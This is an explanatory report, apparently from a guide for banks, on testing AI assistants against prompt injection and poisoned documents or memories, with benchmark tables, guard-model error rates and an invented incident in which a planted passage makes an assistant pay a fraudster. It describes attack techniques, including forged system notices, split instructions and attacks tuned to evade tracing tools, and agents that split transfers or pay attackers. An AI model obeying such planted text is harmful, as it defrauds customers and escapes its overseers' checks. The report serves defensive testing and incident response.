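The most detailed public test of financial agents is *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026). It contains 31 scenarios built from real regulatory cases, each with a working database, permission checks and an audit log. The scenarios include 107 vulnerabilities, which are specific ways for an agent to break the rules: 37 compliance violations, 30 fraudulent approvals, 19 bypassed permissions, 13 information leaks and 8 ways of avoiding an audit.

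Experts wrote an attack for each vulnerability, language models produced variants, and experts checked them. There were eight techniques per vulnerability, for a total of 856 attacks. Some attacks forge a system notice or a tool's data, and others use role play, hypothetical questions, encoded text, false authority, emotional pressure or gradual escalation. An attack succeeds if the agent's tool call, the state of the database and the conversation together meet the conditions for a vulnerability. In one scenario, the attacker tells an agent that reviews international transfers that a request is a system test, and the agent splits a transfer of one million into ten smaller ones, which avoids the reporting rule for large sums.

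| Model | Average attack success | Weakest area | Vulnerabilities broken by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | Insurance, 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | Insurance, 62.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | Securities, 52.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | Insurance, 56.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | Risk management, 37.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | Risk management, 32.5% | 55.1% |
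| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | Compliance, 32.8% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | Compliance, 24.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | Compliance, 14.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | Compliance, 11.5% | 26.2% |

Yang and colleagues write that insurance is the weakest area for most models, but their table shows this for only three of the ten models. The insurance label is also doubtful, because the four scenarios listed under it in the appendix are about supply-chain credit, wealth products, debt collection and trust products, while the automated review of insurance claims is listed under credit. The published percentages for credit and compliance correspond to whole numbers of attacks only if the researchers used this grouping. An insurer therefore can't conclude from these results that claims handling is especially risky, or that it is safe.

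The paper's discussion also reports a 64.5% success rate for gradual escalation against Qwen3-Max, but the table lists 38.3%. In the table, 64.5% is the rate for role play and for forged system notices.

Role play succeeded most often, at about 33% on average, and encoded text least often, at about 21%. But the order changes from model to model. Forged system notices were one of the two most successful techniques against Qwen3-Max but the least successful against Haiku 4.5, where emotional pressure worked best. A bank that switches models therefore can't test the new one with only the attacks that worked on the old one.

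FinVault mostly tests direct prompt injection, because its attacks arrive as requests from the user, even when the text pretends to come from someone else. It does not measure whether a planted passage gets retrieved, whether a payment reference can steer the answer to an ordinary question, or whether a false memory survives until next month. Many of its agents also do the work of bank staff, such as approving loans, which the example bank's assistant cannot do. The attacks did not adapt to each model. The ranking is out of date because the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and several newer ones resist injection better. FinVault's scenarios and its method of checking the database are still useful to a bank.

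### False alarms in a million messages

Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models on the attacks and on 107 harmless requests:

| Guard model | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.91% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged harmless requests more often than attacks. Yang and colleagues call LLaMA Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but its usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the example bank receives a million messages and 100 of them are attacks. The guard catches

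$$100\times 0.611\approx 61$$

attacks and raises

$$999{,}900\times 0.2991\approx 299{,}000$$

false alarms. Only about one alarm in 4,900 is real. At a minute per alarm, staff would spend nearly 5,000 hours finding 61 attacks, and they would still miss 39. Blocking every flagged message instead would stop three in ten ordinary requests.

The same guard can be more useful where attacks make up a larger share of messages. Suppose 2,000 of those messages lead to a draft payment to a new payee, and 50 of the attacks are among them. If its error rates stay the same, the guard catches about 31 attacks and raises about 583 false alarms, so about one alarm in 20 is real. A bank could reasonably add an extra check on those payments.

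The figure of 29.91% is uncertain because it comes from 32 of only 107 requests. The true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 40%, and a bank's own customers write differently. A guard with a low false-alarm rate can also miss attacks. When Jia and colleagues ran PromptGuard on 311 agent steps from FinVault attacks, it flagged none of them, because it checks for typical injection phrases and these attacks rely on impersonation and forged documents.

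### Eight attempts at the same weakness

Claude Haiku 4.5's average of 6.7% is the chance that one attack succeeds. A fraudster can try all eight techniques on the same vulnerability. If each attempt had an independent 6.7% chance, the share of vulnerabilities broken at least once would be

$$1-(1-0.067)^8\approx 0.43$$

The measured share was 26.17% (28 of the 107). The attempts are not independent, because a vulnerability that one technique can exploit can often be exploited by others, while many withstand all eight. The average therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do, and the formula overstates it.

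The pattern also explains why Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules slightly more often than Haiku 4.5 but on fewer vulnerabilities. On average, almost three techniques succeeded on each vulnerability where Sonnet failed, compared with two for Haiku. Fixing 22 vulnerabilities would have prevented all of Sonnet's failures in this test, while Haiku would have needed 28 fixes.

Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers reached 33.6% of their targets within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, they would have reached 99% within 100. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate against this model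 was 0.5%, but that figure counts every attempt by every participant, including the weak ones. A bank comparing suppliers has to check which of these measures a quoted success rate uses.

The bank should report its own assistant's results separately for each attack goal, with the number of attempts beside each result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, describes a January 2025 test of a model that is now old. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. Neither average shows which goals the attacks achieved, although a ransom attack would do far more harm than a harmless email.

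### No successes in 90 trials

Suppose the bank plants 90 different payment references and none of them leads to a payment order. The true success rate, $p$, may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce no successes in 90 trials at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{90}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/90}\approx 0.033$$

So at 95% confidence the bank can rule out only rates above about 3.3%. If a fraudster sent such references to 10,000 customers who then asked about their spending, a rate just below that limit would mean over 300 unwanted payment orders. When no trial succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this limit, so the bank needs about 3,000 trials without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

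The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the bank will face. Running one text 90 times satisfies neither condition. Even testing 3,000 varied texts puts no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who finds a better one, so the bank should never present this figure as the risk to its customers. The calculation is more reliable for harmless traffic, where nobody is trying to beat the test. If a guard flags none of 107 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate could still be 2.8%, or 28,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

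### Attacks through live channels

Newer benchmarks cover some of what FinVault leaves out. In May 2026, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The agent had local files, web access, working test accounts for email and group chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 cases cover five malicious goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent emails, transaction records and changes to security settings.

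| Where the planted text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

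The group-chat attacks worked on every model because OpenClaw placed messages from anyone in the group in the user role, as if the agent's owner had written them. These attacks account for 15 of the 18 successes against Opus 4.6. In the other 154 cases, three attacks succeeded. Most of the failures therefore came from the software around the model, but a bank that read only the total success rate of 10.7% might look for a better model. The example bank has no group chats, but its programmers could make the same mistake by placing retrieved passages, or messages from another holder of a joint account, in the user role.

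The totals also depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. If they had written as many code-link cases as email cases, every total would have been much higher. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing precise rates from only four code-link cases. They ran no repeated trials and published no confidence intervals, and the judge came from the same model family as one of the agents it judged.

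They then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex with both in place, and the rules interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the researchers had written the rules for these particular attacks. Even if the 169 cases were a random sample of new attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.8%.

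LivePI's email and document attacks resemble an uploaded invoice or a pasted letter more closely than FinVault's attacks do. But LivePI doesn't test whether an assistant keeps different customers' information separate, and it doesn't test memory over many sessions. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many financial AI defences on simplified benchmarks. For now, a bank has to build most of the missing tests itself.

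### Results that should block a release

Some controls are supposed to work every time because ordinary software enforces them. One failure of such a control is a bug, however many other trials went well. The example bank should not release a version if the tests produce any of these results:

- Customer B's data enters A's context, answers or cache without B's permission.
- The payment system accepts an order without A's approval, with details that differ from those A approved, or above a limit.
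- The memory store accepts anything outside its fixed fields, or the assistant takes a payee from memory.
- The chat window runs a script, makes an unlisted link clickable or displays a request for a password.
- Staff cannot switch off the payment tool in the middle of a conversation.

The last test is easy to forget. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the released code of seven AI trading systems and found no loss or position limits outside the model in any of them. It also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to switch off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

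Other results are rates, and the bank should set a limit for each before testing. It might accept false statements caused by planted text in 1% of trials about opening hours, but require a lower rate for fees. It should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit, so that a small test is less likely to pass by luck. If the assistant attempts more forbidden tool calls than before but the software blocks them, the bank can still release it after finding the cause.

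A bank also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the assistant can fail. Two monitors in Jia and colleagues' test approved hardly any legitimate requests, and a bank that looked only at attacks would have chosen one of them. If the new version of the assistant completes noticeably fewer ordinary tasks than the old one, customers will go back to the phone line, or staff will be under pressure to loosen the checks.

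### Retesting after a change

The bank should retest the assistant when it changes the model, but rewording the prompt may matter as much. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, changing only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. The bank should also retest after changing a tool or its description, the embedding model, a filter's threshold or the way the software assembles the context. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the bank should ask for a fixed version and run a small sample of tests every day to detect changes.

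The retest could go as follows:

1. The testers record the exact version of every part, and run the old and new assistants on the same attacks and harmless requests.
2. They compare the results case by case, since two versions with the same success rate can fail on different attacks.
3. They spend a fixed number of attempts developing new attacks against the new version.
4. They add every successful attack to the collection for next time, but keep some cases secret from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise fix only the wording in the test.

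Only cases with different results matter for the comparison. Suppose the new version fails on 12 attacks that the old one resisted, and resists 3 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally safe, each of these 15 cases would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 12 to 3 or worse, in either direction, would then happen about 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably weaker. Testers don't need this calculation for a control that should never fail, because one new failure is enough.

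Testing a new model only with old attacks can make it look much safer than it is. When CAISI tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the updated model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank.

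The tests of fixed controls take few enough resources to run automatically on every version of the software. Developing new attacks takes staff and computing time, so the bank can reserve it for when the model, prompt or tools change. It should still repeat this work every few months if nothing has changed, because attackers will have learned new methods. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their attacks quarterly for that reason.

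## Detecting an attack, undoing it and reporting it

Some attacks will succeed despite the tests, and the bank then has to find everyone affected and repair the damage. Suppose the example bank launched its assistant before finishing its controls. Policies and research still share one document store, and the assistant saves free-text memories. Customers can also let it pay up to €200 a day without asking each time.

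### An odd link in an answer

Customer B asks what it costs to withdraw a one-year deposit early. The assistant gives the correct charge, then advises B to register the deposit at an unfamiliar web address and move savings to a "protected" account, and provides the account number. B taps the button to report a bad answer.

An employee opens the log for that answer and searches for the address in everything the model received. The address appears in a research passage that quotes a website. This search would have missed the address if the attacker had split it into pieces, as in the test with two one-cent transfers.

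Staff switch off the payment tool and remove the passage from the search before investigating further. They keep a sealed copy of the passage with its provenance, as evidence and so that they can look for other copies. Then they search the bank's records, with these invented results:

| What staff look for | What they find |
|---|---|
| Answers with the passage in the context | 412 answers to 380 customers |
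| Those that displayed the address | 251 answers to 240 customers |
| Memories saved while the passage was in the context | 38 |
| Later answers that used one of those memories but not the passage | 57 |
| Payments to the account in the passage | 11, totalling €13,300 |

Searching only for the passage would have missed the 57 later answers. The assistant made nine of the payments, for €200 each. Two customers typed the account number into the ordinary payment form and sent a total of €11,500, so staff have to search the payment system as well as the assistant's tool calls.

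The bank could have noticed the attack without B. Ordinary code can count answers that contain an address not on the bank's list, or alert staff when several unrelated customers start paying the same new account. A false fee leaves no such pattern, so the bank would have to rely on customers' reports and compare answers with the fee table.

### What the bank must have logged

The investigation is possible only if the bank recorded the following for every answer:

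| Record | What investigators use it for |
|---|---|
| Number and version of each retrieved passage | Finding other answers that the planted text could have influenced |
| Each memory write, with its provenance and whatever else was in the context | Finding memories that may contain the planted text |
| Number of each recalled memory | Finding later answers that those memories could have influenced |
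| Arguments of each tool call, and the source of each value | Finding payments that used the planted account number |
| Confirmation screen, customer's approval and any standing permission | Establishing what the customer agreed to |
| Versions of the model, prompt and filters | Reproducing the answer |
| The answer as displayed | Establishing what the customer saw |

Recording a passage's version as well as its number matters because staff may have edited the passage since the attack, and investigators who had only the number would then find the corrected text. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggested keeping similar records in its 2026 oversight report, including logs of prompts, outputs, and which model version a firm used and when.

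These logs reduce customers' privacy even if the general log contains only record numbers. A passage about debt relief in someone's log reveals what that person asked about. The bank can replace customer numbers with codes, give the key to a separate team, and record every lookup. The text of a deleted memory also stays in the restricted log until that log expires, and the bank should explain this on the memory page.

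The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so the bank needs a reason for each retention period. Keeping the full text for 30 days would be enough for most investigations. The bank has to keep the record numbers longer, because a planted memory can stay dormant for 90 days and EU customers have up to 13 months to dispute a payment. For older cases, investigators can look up the passages and transactions by number, but they won't have the customer's exact question.

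The logs also contain the attacker's text. If staff ask another AI system to summarise the logs, the planted instructions may work on that system too.

### Tracing an answer to its source

B's case was easy to trace because the address appeared word for word in one of only a few passages. Staff may need software to find the text responsible when the context contains 50 passages or a long contract and the answer paraphrases its source.

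*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, the first system for tracing poisoning attacks on document search. When a customer reports a wrong answer, the software retrieves the top passages for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one led to that answer. It removes the flagged passages and searches again until it has a full set of unflagged ones.

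Planted text can mislead a model that is asked to judge it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGForensics, which relies on a model's verdict, missed 61% to 80% of the texts planted by four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, in tests on Natural Questions. The paper's own system, RAGOrigin, uses scores instead of a model's verdict. It first narrows the search by testing successive groups of passages to see which reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each remaining passage on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning, and how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer. Finally, it splits the passages into two clusters by average score and identifies the higher-scoring cluster as the source of the wrong answer.

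In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. It took about two seconds per answer on eight graphics processors. But the method always sorts texts into two clusters, harmless and planted, so staff must first establish that an attack caused the wrong answer. Otherwise they might delete genuine passages when the model itself made the mistake.

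AttnTrace, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much each token influences the processing of another. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works poorly, for two reasons. Most of the useful signal is in a few tokens, often punctuation marks, and several planted passages with the same goal divide the attention among themselves. AttnTrace therefore averages only the $K$ highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context, in which planted passages are less likely to appear together. If $e(C_b,t)$ is the score of passage $t$ in subset $C_b$, the final score over $B$ subsets is

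$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}[t\in C_b]\;e(C_b,t)$$

where passages missing from a subset score zero for it. By default, $K$ is 5, and the software draws 30 subsets, each with 40% of the passages. It reports the five passages with the highest final scores.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on planted false answers and on instructions that an attacker had split into four pieces and scattered through the context. The table gives the share of planted texts each system found and its time per answer.

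| System | False answers found | Time | Split instructions found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 90–99% | 170–173 s | 1–13% | 324–485 s |
| RAGOrigin | 97–99% | 4 s | 28–37% | 9–13 s |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 s | 77–87% | 16–27 s |

RAGOrigin is the better choice for an ordinary false passage because it is faster and slightly more accurate. It scores each text separately, so it does badly when no single text causes the answer. A bank would need AttnTrace for an instruction split across several payments. When set to report ten texts instead of five, AttnTrace found 88% to 98% of the pieces, but more than half of the texts it reported were harmless. Staff should therefore review the reported texts before deleting any.

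A bank that rents a model can't read the model's attention weights, but it can run AttnTrace on the same context and answer using a small open model. For answers written by GPT-5, this method found 92% of planted instructions, and removing the texts it reported cut attack success from 60% to zero.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack, in which software optimised the planted text to produce the false answer while drawing little of the model's attention. The attack still changed 94% to 98% of answers, but AttnTrace found the planted text every time. The test covered only 50 questions, and AttnTrace's own developers designed the attack. RAGOrigin had also withstood three adaptive attacks by its own developers before the split instructions exposed its weakness.

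Traceback can also help detect attacks. On long contexts, the guard model DataSentinel flagged every harmless case as an attack. When AttnTrace first picked out the three most influential passages, false alarms fell to 6%, but the guard then missed up to 21% of attacks. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which works without a report of a wrong answer and runs faster than RAGForensics. Running traceback on every answer would add delay, so the bank could reserve it for reported answers and a daily sample.

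### Removing the copies in memory

Deleting the research passage stops the search from retrieving it but leaves the 38 memories, which are separate records. If the software also merges each customer's memories into a summary, the false account number may be there too. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that deleting one object doesn't show that its influence is gone from summaries, search indexes and caches.

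*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants could still reveal deleted information. The researchers gave an assistant a secret code, let the software build a summary of its records, and then deleted the original record. In about two thirds of cases, one direct question still recovered the code from a small Qwen model. Assistants that had never received the code never produced it, so the model was not guessing. In another test, the full code was gone but its three parts remained in separate records, and models reassembled it 62% to 99% of the time. Searching the memory store for the attacker's exact account number is therefore not enough to confirm that the number can't be recovered.

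Recovery fell to zero when the software followed the provenance of each summary, deleted every summary built from the original record, and rebuilt it from the remaining ones. This was an ideal case, because the summaries were word-for-word copies and the provenance was complete. At the example bank, the procedure would be:

1. List every memory saved while the passage was in the context.
2. List every summary built from those memories, and anything built from those summaries, until the list stops growing.
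3. Delete the listed items along with their embeddings and any cached answers, and rebuild the summaries from what remains.
4. Ask the affected questions again in new conversations, on copies of the affected accounts and on matching test accounts that never received the passage.

Undoing an attack by deleting every memory derived from it can also delete a lot of harmless material. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a test on ten long conversations in which forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each summary covered four turns. A bank that may have to undo an attack should therefore have each summary cover only a few turns.

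Some memories mix true and false content, such as a note that B saves €400 a month and has to register the deposit at the false address. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures and found that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, but no automatic procedure could handle mixed memories. Software that looks for suspicious wording achieved almost nothing, because a false fact can be worded like a true one. The bank should stop the assistant from using mixed memories and let the customer correct them on the memory page.

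There is little other evidence on how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found only 27 that offered any way to return to an earlier state, and none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The bank should rehearse the procedure on its test system before needing it.

### Recovering the money and telling customers

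The example bank can't simply take the money back, so it asks the receiving bank to freeze the account and return the 11 payments. The fraudster may already have moved the money.

Staff should phone the 11 customers who paid and urgently warn the other customers who saw the address. Anyone who entered a password on the fraudster's site needs a new one, and the bank has to check that account for unfamiliar logins. Staff should also check the answers the remaining customers received, since the passage may have changed the advice even where the address didn't appear.

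The bank should send the notice through the app's own code and by letter, not through the assistant. The notice should quote the false advice, describe what the bank has deleted and give the phone number printed on the customer's card. It should not include a link, because that would look too much like the attack.

### Who else the bank must tell

The example bank is in the EU, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology incidents at financial firms, GDPR covers personal data, and the second Payment Services Directive covers refunds. The main US rules are Regulation E, which covers consumers' electronic transfers, and the Safeguards Rule, which covers customer data at non-bank financial firms, including lenders.

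| Rule | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Intermediate report 72 hours after that notice, final report a month later |
| GDPR, data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
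| GDPR, customers | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| Payment Services Directive | A customer reports an unauthorised payment | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and informs the authority |
| Regulation E | A customer reports an error or unauthorised transfer | Generally 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if the bank provisionally refunds the money |
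| Safeguards Rule | Someone acquires unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers without authorisation | Notice to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days of discovery |

Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data losses, or if it crosses two other thresholds. The other thresholds include 100,000 clients or 10% of the service's users, and costs above €100,000. The example incident is well below these, unless staff time and compensation raise the cost. It is less clear whether planting text on a website that the bank then copies counts as unauthorised access to the bank's systems. Because the first notice is due so soon, the bank should settle that question with its supervisor before an incident.

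GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data, which could cover a false memory. An attack counts as a breach much more clearly if the fraudster used stolen passwords to get into accounts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 hours to 96 and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches, so a bank should check which version of the rule is in force.

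The Safeguards Rule doesn't cover US banks, but they must report serious computer-security incidents to their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. In its 2026 report, FINRA warns that AI agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person must approve them, but adds no reporting deadline for agents.

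Singapore's central bank, MAS, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, call for clear accountability and take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). A bank remains responsible for AI that a supplier built or runs (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026), so it can't blame the model's developer for B's answer. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on more specific guidance for agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). The guidelines do not settle who pays for a loss. A separate MAS notice already requires banks to report serious incidents within an hour of discovering them.

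### Did the customer authorise the payment?

Six of the nine customers whose assistants paid the fraudster had approved the payment on the confirmation screen. They agreed to the amount and the account, so under current EU rules the bank can probably treat the payments as authorised, even though the customers were wrong about who would receive the money. They might still claim compensation because the bank's app misled them. The other three had given standing permission and never saw the payment.

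*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British research institute RUSI on 2 December 2026, discusses a similar case under UK law. A small business lets its own AI agent pay invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a fraudster. UK law, like EU law, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance. The bank can therefore argue that the business chose to delegate these payments and accepted the risk of a bad decision.

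The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever had hidden an instruction in an invoice. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose the recipient, and the rules don't specify which one a customer gives when setting up an agent. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into authorising a payment. But that scheme covers cases where fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts, so the business could be unable to recover its money under either set of rules.

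US banks are trying to settle by contract who is liable for what AI agents do. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have made customers responsible for what outside AI agents do on their accounts, including their mistakes (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). Bank of America is restricting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

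The argument for making the customer pay is weaker when the assistant belongs to the bank, because the customer didn't choose the model and couldn't inspect the document store or remove the planted passage. Regulation E's definition of unauthorised transfers excludes those made by someone to whom the customer gave access, and a bank could cite this exclusion against a customer who used an outside agent. The definition also excludes transfers initiated by the bank itself, but under the official commentary customers are not liable for an employee's erroneous or fraudulent transfers. A customer could argue that the bank's assistant is closer to an employee than to an outside agent, although the regulation predates such assistants and doesn't mention them.

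The outcome of the dispute also depends on evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. The example bank can avoid this problem with its own assistant by storing the exact permission the customer gave. This record would help in the EU, where the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

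The bank should refund the three customers without waiting for a court to decide. Its daily limit keeps the cost to €600, which is probably less than it would cost to dispute the claims. It should then limit standing permission to payees the customer has already approved, so that a payment to any other account is clearly outside what the customer agreed to.
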